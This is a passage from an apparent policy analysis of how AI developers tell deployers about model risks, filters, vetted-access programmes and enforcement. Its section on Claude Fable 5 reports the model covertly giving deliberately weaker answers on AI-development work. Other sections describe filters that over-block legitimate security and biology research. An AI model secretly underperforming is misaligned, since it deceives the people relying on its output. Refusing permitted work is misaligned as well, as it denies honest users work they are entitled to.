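The software company might also need a line about security features it hopes to sell. OpenAI doesn't let organisations with managed workspaces extend their vetted cybersecurity access to customers. Anthropic takes applications for some defensive products, but not for products whose users can prompt the model. A company that obtained vetted access for its own engineers could easily assume that the access covered its customers too.

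The biotechnology firm's notice is mainly meant to keep scientists from assuming that a model's "High" rating concerns pathogens. The firm would need a separate biology notice, with examples of experiments that filters might interrupt. It should also tell the firm to show scientists which model answered, because a request that falls back to a weaker model might get a worse answer. In earlier advice on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggested that businesses log blocked requests and look for patterns in those blocked by mistake, which would give the firm evidence to send to the developer.

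### Testing whether the notices work

A developer could test the notices before sending them out by recruiting people who make these decisions at real businesses and randomly assigning them to two groups. One group would get the existing material, such as a summary of the system card, and the other would get the new notice. Everyone would then read a scenario about a business and choose what the business should do. Before the test, a panel of experts would decide the right answer for each scenario and discard any they could not agree on.

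The scenarios should change a detail from the notice, so that a banker has to apply the condition. If the banker reads "no extra action" and then answers a question about the same chat assistant, the test measures little more than memory.

| Scenario | Expert answer | What a wrong answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's assistant only answers questions about cards | Keep the model and change nothing | Needless alarm |
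| The bank wants the same assistant to run code on internal systems | Read the notice for agents and set limits first | False reassurance |
| The software company's agent has open internet access | Restrict it before upgrading | False reassurance |
| The biotechnology firm wants to know whether the model is dangerous in biology | Look for the separate biology rating | Confusion about what the rating covers |

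The test needs some scenarios that call for action and some where doing nothing is correct. Otherwise, a notice that frightened everybody into adding restrictions would get a perfect score. The researchers should also report the two kinds of mistake separately, because a needless restriction inconveniences the bank, while a missed one could let the agent attack a stranger.

The number of participants depends on how large an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 50% of readers choose correctly with the existing material and the developer hopes to raise this to 70%. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

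n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7, and p̄ is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the notice made no difference, the test would wrongly detect a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so if the improvement were real, the test would detect it 80% of the time.

- The first part is 1.96 × √0.48, or about 1.358.
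- The second part is 0.84 × √(0.25 + 0.21), or about 0.571 before rounding 0.84.
- Their sum is 1.929, which gives about 3.72 when squared.
- Dividing 3.72 by 0.2², or 0.04, gives 93.

The test therefore needs about 93 people per group, or 186 in all. If the results came out exactly as expected, about 47 people in the first group and 65 in the second would answer correctly. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take about 388 people per group.

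These numbers apply to one scenario and one kind of deployer. To reach separate conclusions about banks, software companies and biotechnology firms, the researchers would need 93 people for each document in each industry, or 558 in total. Ten employees of the same bank would provide less evidence than ten independent people, because they share training and habits. Letting each person try both documents would reduce the number of people needed, but what they learned from the first document could affect their answers on the second.

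With 186 people, the test would still be larger than RiskRAG's study of 115 professionals, and a company with thousands of business customers could run it. It would show whether people can use a notice once they have it open. To find out whether they open it, the developer could send the notice to a random half of its consenting customers and later compare how the two halves had set up their agents.

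### How notices can fail

False reassurance is the most dangerous failure for the software company. A sentence like "we have added safeguards" might suggest that the developer has dealt with the problem, even though the company is still responsible for the agent's permissions. Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance that something will go wrong, because people take more risks when they read only the chance that it won't. By that advice, OpenAI should write that Astra, with its ordinary safeguards on, completed 2.4% of requests for a working attack, rather than that 97.6% failed.

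A developer also has good reason to keep the line on uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of an argument that a model was safe from cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that depended on seven separate points, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that developers could achieve this, especially for points about future events.

Efforts to avoid alarm can remove useful information. OpenAI's older messages told some users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" or biological risk. The newer message says that a request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. OpenAI's help article says the message doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. The new wording is less accusing, but it no longer identifies the danger the system was looking for. A biotechnology firm would find it harder to tell whether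 its virology questions or its analysis code had caused the delay. Anthropic's categories show that a developer can name the subject without accusing anyone.

Developers risk little by publishing generic advice, but deployers can easily ignore it. OpenAI recommends in its general safety guide that businesses test their products against hostile inputs, have people review outputs, and require users to log in. This advice is sensible, but it would apply equally to a model with no dangerous capabilities. A developer can check a notice by asking which instructions it would remove if the model had a lower rating. If it would remove none, the notice doesn't help deployers respond to the rating.

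Notices also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's page on biology checks still refers to GPT-5 in its text but uses GPT-6.1 Terra in its sample code, so readers can't tell whether the same rules apply to both. According to Anthropic's page on model switching, Opus 5.5 isn't available in the programme for vetted security work, although Anthropic opened the programme to that model in October. According to an earlier version of the programme's own page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any product that customers would use themselves. It now accepts applications for some of these products. A software company that relied on a saved copy of the earlier page could have abandoned a product that it could now apply to sell.

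A date and a list of the models covered would let readers spot such conflicts. Developers can also announce changes in advance. Anthropic, for example, warns that stricter security requirements for its basic tier of vetted access begin on 15 December 2026. An unannounced change can hurt people the safeguards were meant to protect. Techzine reports that after an update, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began blocking material in an app that helps victims of sexual violence record their experiences, even when developers had set the model to allow such material.

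The last failure is giving deployers responsibilities they can't carry out. In a forum thread, *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked why Anthropic's filter had stopped a request. Cursor replied that it only passed on the decision and couldn't change it, and suggested switching models or applying to Anthropic's vetted programme. In another thread, *Cyber blocks*, a user had tried to apply, but Anthropic had sent them back to Cursor, which did not yet offer a way to do so, and neither company could solve the user's problem. Anthropic has since added a route for platforms that support the programme.

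Before publishing an instruction, a developer should check that the deployer has the information, skill and technical control to follow it. The software company can restrict its agent's internet access and require a bank card before a blocked user opens a new account. It can't judge from a few lines of code whether a stranger has permission to test a hospital's network, so judgements like that have to stay with the developer or someone else who can make them.

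## Restrictions that do not depend on the deployer's understanding

A developer can restrict a model directly, which gives people some protection even if the deployer never reads a notice or system card. For example, a filter that blocks a request for ransomware makes the intended victims safer. The deployer still has to decide what its product does when the filter blocks an honest customer, and each of the other restrictions also leaves it with decisions to make.

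### Five kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who decides | What the deployer sees | What the deployer must still understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that is on by default | The developer | A delay, an error or an answer from a weaker model | How its software should handle a block |
| Identity check | The developer | A request for documents | Which people and accounts the approval covers |
| Access tier for vetted users | The developer, sometimes with a government | Fewer refusals for a named team and purpose | Whether it may pass the access on to customers |
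| Usage policy | The developer writes it and the deployer accepts it by contract | Terms, and possibly a warning | Which of its own customers' uses would break it |
| Withheld release | The developer or a government | No access, or a sudden loss of access | Which other model it could use |

OpenAI's filters for GPT-6 Astra run without the deployer having to switch them on. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model as it writes, and pauses the answer if they suggest that harmful content is coming.

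A filter cannot identify the person making a request, so developers add identity checks for sensitive work. OpenAI says that individuals who want fewer refusals on security tasks need a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key for signing in. Anthropic asks individuals for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but they do not show what a verified user plans to do.

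Developers sometimes hold back a whole model. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but released no model of that class to the public until June, partly because of Mythos's hacking skill (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). OpenAI held back only some of Astra's capabilities, and planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to other vetted users.

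Governments can also restrict access to a model after its release. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A bank whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have needed another model for nearly three weeks, however well it understood Fable 5.

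Once restored, Fable 5 would pass requests for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

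### How OpenAI responds to suspicious requests

OpenAI sorts biology and chemistry requests by risk. It may first delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs extra checks. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

An organisation can lose access sooner under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules than under its biology rules. Once suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews what happened. The biology rules give an organisation seven days to fix a problem, whereas the seven days in the cybersecurity rules appear to be the length of the suspension. An engineer who knew only the biology rules might wrongly expect time to fix the problem before losing access.

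Safety identifiers, the codes that distinguish a deployer's end users, determine how many people a suspension affects.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The whole organisation loses access if high-risk requests continue after the warning | OpenAI can block one user when it is highly confident of a violation |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation | OpenAI may suspend one user, after human review and warnings |

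Suppose a customer of the software company repeatedly asks its coding agent to break into a stranger's network. Without customer identifiers, OpenAI can see only that the requests come from the software company. To add them, the company can scramble each customer's email address or account number into a code that doesn't reveal the original, then send that code with each of the customer's requests. The codes don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so if the company later adds a voice feature that uses a different interface, it has to send them there as well.

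Even with identifiers, the organisation can lose all access if its users repeatedly break the rules. If OpenAI mistakenly blocks a scientist working in biology, it also currently can't unblock that scientist's identifier. The software company could issue a new one, but OpenAI tells deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the two would look the same from outside the company.

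For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also blocks individual cybersecurity requests, sometimes partway through an answer. This could stop a coding agent in the middle of changing a file, so the customer's software has to be able to undo a half-finished change.

A deployer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can contact OpenAI's support staff. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if available and a short description of the task. The deployer should save these details automatically, because a customer probably wrote the request and may not remember it. OpenAI has a separate appeal process for account warnings and closures, and doesn't guarantee that a review will restore access.

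OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool", because the same knowledge can serve both attackers and defenders. The company can also take milder steps, such as moving an account to stricter filters or prompting the user to apply for vetted access.

### An example with 100,000 users

Suppose that 10 of the software company's 100,000 users are malicious. A filter flags 90% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the others.

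- Malicious users flagged: 90% of 10, or 9.
- Honest users flagged: 0.1% of 99,990, or about 100.
- Total flagged: about 109, of whom 9, or about 8%, are malicious.

The filter wrongly flags only one honest user in a thousand, but more than nine in ten of the people it flags are honest, because honest users vastly outnumber malicious ones.

| Response | Malicious users stopped | Honest users who lose access |
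|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole product | 10 | 99,990 |
| Block everyone the filter flags | 9 | About 100 |
| Have people review the flags first | 9 | About 5 |

The last row shows the result if reviewers confirm all nine malicious users and clear 95 of the 100 honest ones. Of the 14 people still blocked, about 64% would be malicious. Reviewers would have to review only 109 accounts, a small job for a company of this size.

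Suspending the whole product stops one more malicious user than blocking everyone flagged, but it cuts off 99,890 more honest ones. If that malicious user were about to shut down a power grid, a short suspension might be worth it. But they could probably open an account with another product that uses the same model, so the suspension might only delay the attack. A developer that can tell users apart has little reason to suspend the whole product.

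The result depends heavily on whether the 0.1% is a share of users or of requests. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and each honest user sends 100, the chance that it flags a given user at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so it would flag about 9,500 honest users. A developer therefore has good reason to wait for repeated flags before suspending anyone.

False alarms would fall mostly on honest people whose work resembles an attack, not at random as that calculation assumes. Someone who tests hospital networks with permission might trigger the filter every day, while someone building a shopping website might never trigger it. Waiting for repeated flags wouldn't help the tester, who needs a way to show the developer that the work is legitimate.

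### Anthropic's cybersecurity filters

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it published detailed examples of what the model's cybersecurity filters were meant to block, dividing requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
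| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying logs after an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" means both attackers and defenders do this work. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it would prefer to allow, and calls these the "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also interrupts the work of more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

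A deployer can't always use these categories to predict whether a request will be blocked. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so whether a request should be blocked depends partly on what competitors have released. The software company's engineers may not know how hard a flaw is to find until the model has found it.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Anthropic's early data showed no switch to a weaker model in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. It adds that the filters looked quite sensitive in the examples users were posting online. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The 95% figure covers all kinds of work, so the minority of users who work in security could still be blocked frequently.

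### Access for vetted users

Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser filters through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
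| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test their defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The requirements get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its work and confirm that it has basic security measures. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also supply evidence such as professional certificates and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic still prohibits approved applicants from some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

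Approved organisations can still make serious mistakes in managing their access. On most products, the looser filters do not apply until an administrator assigns them to particular staff. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit in the two higher tiers, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. The bank's security team might need to know this during an attack.

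The software company could get Defense Access for its own security staff, but not for its coding agent, because the agent's customers can prompt the model. Anthropic accepts two narrower arrangements for serving customers. In one, the company's staff use the model to do security work for a customer and deliver only a finished report. In the other, customers use a defensive product without directing the model or seeing its raw output. A company that uses either arrangement without approval can lose its place in the programme.

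OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. The rules have changed since Astra's release, so a deployer has to check the current ones for each model. By late November, OpenAI was applying its ordinary safeguards to Astra for organisations approved only for Blue. A security firm that applied for Blue because of the 92% completion rate in Astra's system card could find that approval made almost no difference.

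OpenAI has a separate route for security vendors that want to build its models into products for customers. Its *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Check Point and Cisco among the companies working with OpenAI's cybersecurity models. A firm with its own security products can seek a partnership, but a company that makes a general coding tool has a weaker case.

The biotechnology firm's scientists wouldn't need to understand a virology score to apply for vetted access, but the firm would take on new legal duties. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the firm to name someone to watch for insider threats and to give staff a way to report misconduct. The firm must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party wins damages. OpenAI can end the access at its sole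 discretion, without a refund.

### Cursor users with nowhere to apply

Blocked users may depend on the deployer to get an exemption. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a user developing security software with Cursor reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable there. Most of their prompts triggered a message about restrictions on cyber content, which suggested trying "a less sensitive prompt". This was little help because their whole project was about security.

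Anthropic invited anyone whose legitimate work was blocked to apply through its *Cyber Use Case* form, but it referred this user back to Cursor. Cursor's staff said they were working on access and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

One complaint isn't enough to show how many people had this problem, but under Anthropic's instructions at the time, any user of an outside tool could have had it. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, these users had to apply through the tool's maker, and not every maker took part. Users who connected a tool to their own Anthropic account could apply directly. Anthropic also expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

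Anthropic now lets users of participating tools apply for an exemption through a link from the tool's maker, so the software company has to decide whether to take part. If it doesn't, its honest security customers can't get an exemption through its product, even if Anthropic would have approved them all.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with cybersecurity and biology filters that notified users when a request had been sent to a weaker model. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier AI models, however, it gave deliberately less effective answers without notifying the user, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The restriction covered tasks such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models, according to a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you,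 you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers found the paragraph within hours and objected publicly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in this way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

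Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy the next day. It told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and that deployers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the filters.

A hidden limit helps the developer because people who don't know they have been caught can't easily work out how to rephrase a request. But it misleads honest deployers. If a customer of the software company had been building training software, the agent might have produced poor code without reporting an error. The company could have spent days looking for a fault in its own product. With a visible refusal, it could have sent the request to a different model or told the customer what had happened.

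The case also shows that even an accurate disclosure can be of little use to deployers. The people who found the paragraph were specialists with a strong interest in AI research. The bank would have had no reason to look for it, and the software company would have had to read a very long document at launch to learn that some answers might be worse than the model was capable of giving.

### Whether anyone reads or enforces usage policies

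A deployer accepts the developer's usage policy when it signs up and must then make sure its users follow it. The software company can't assume that its 100,000 users will click a link in its terms and read the developer's policy, because people often don't read privacy notices, which reach them in much the same way.

A company that hosts its own model can enforce its rules even if the deployer hasn't read them. According to its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic uses detection and monitoring to enforce its rules, and may warn customers, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or end the service. A blocked request doesn't by itself mean that a customer has broken the policy. A bank's compliance staff who didn't know this might investigate an employee because a filter had wrongly blocked a question about fraud.

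OpenAI likewise sends warnings for some violations and gives the customer time to correct the problem. Its help page on warnings and closures doesn't give the number of accounts OpenAI closes or the share of appeals that succeed, so deployers can't tell from it how likely a closure is or how often OpenAI reverses a mistaken one. Publishing those two figures would help the software company decide how much to spend on preparing for a suspension.

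### Benefits and costs of restrictions

Restrictions protect people who have no dealings with the deployer, even if the deployer has little financial reason to protect them. A developer can also look for patterns across many sessions and accounts, which helps it detect an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces.

OpenAI's tests suggest that these protections have become much harder to defeat. Without its additional filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the prompts were built to beat earlier models. Four outside firms then tested the safeguards and found no way past them that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with attacks, which OpenAI then took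 steps to block. The software company should expect the filters to stop most attempts, but still limit what its agent can do.

These restrictions burden some honest users more than others. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reported that OpenAI's model refused to answer research questions. The virologist was using a personal account, and their university had no institutional account through which to apply for vetted access. This is one person's report, but the difficulty is predictable when only organisations can apply. Small laboratories may also go without access if they can't assign someone to the paperwork, as a large drug company can.

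Restrictions also give developers considerable power over who may do certain kinds of work. When Anthropic assesses an organisation, it considers the laws of the country where the organisation operates and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but a rejected company cannot appeal to an independent body within the programme. The Fable 5 limits made this concern more concrete because Anthropic defended them partly on grounds of national security, but they also enforced its ban on using its models to build competing ones.

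Deployers are often badly placed to set these restrictions. The software company, for example, lacks the information and would lose money by turning customers away. Governments have more legitimacy, but the export controls of June 2026 led to two models being shut down for all users. These problems are a good reason to let developers set restrictions, but they don't justify letting developers do so in secret or hear every appeal themselves. Developers could easily make blocks visible and give reasons for them, and an outside reviewer could handle disputes over refusals of vetted access.

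Privacy is harder to reconcile with enforcement. Anthropic generally requires participants in its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. A bank's security team might want the programme's looser filters to investigate a break-in, but the logs it would send could contain customers' details. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, a bank without an exemption has to choose between using the looser filters and following its own data rules. Safety identifiers intrude less on privacy because they don't reveal users' names.

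Most of these restrictions fail once a model's weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the filters and identity checks. The licence may still ban harmful uses, but to enforce the ban the developer would have to find out who had broken it.

Open-weight models can also make restrictions on hosted models less useful. Anthropic allows Fable 5 to look for software flaws that many other models can find, because blocking those requests would hold back defenders and do little to stop attackers. By the same reasoning, as open-weight models improve, developers will have fewer requests worth blocking unless their hosted models stay ahead.
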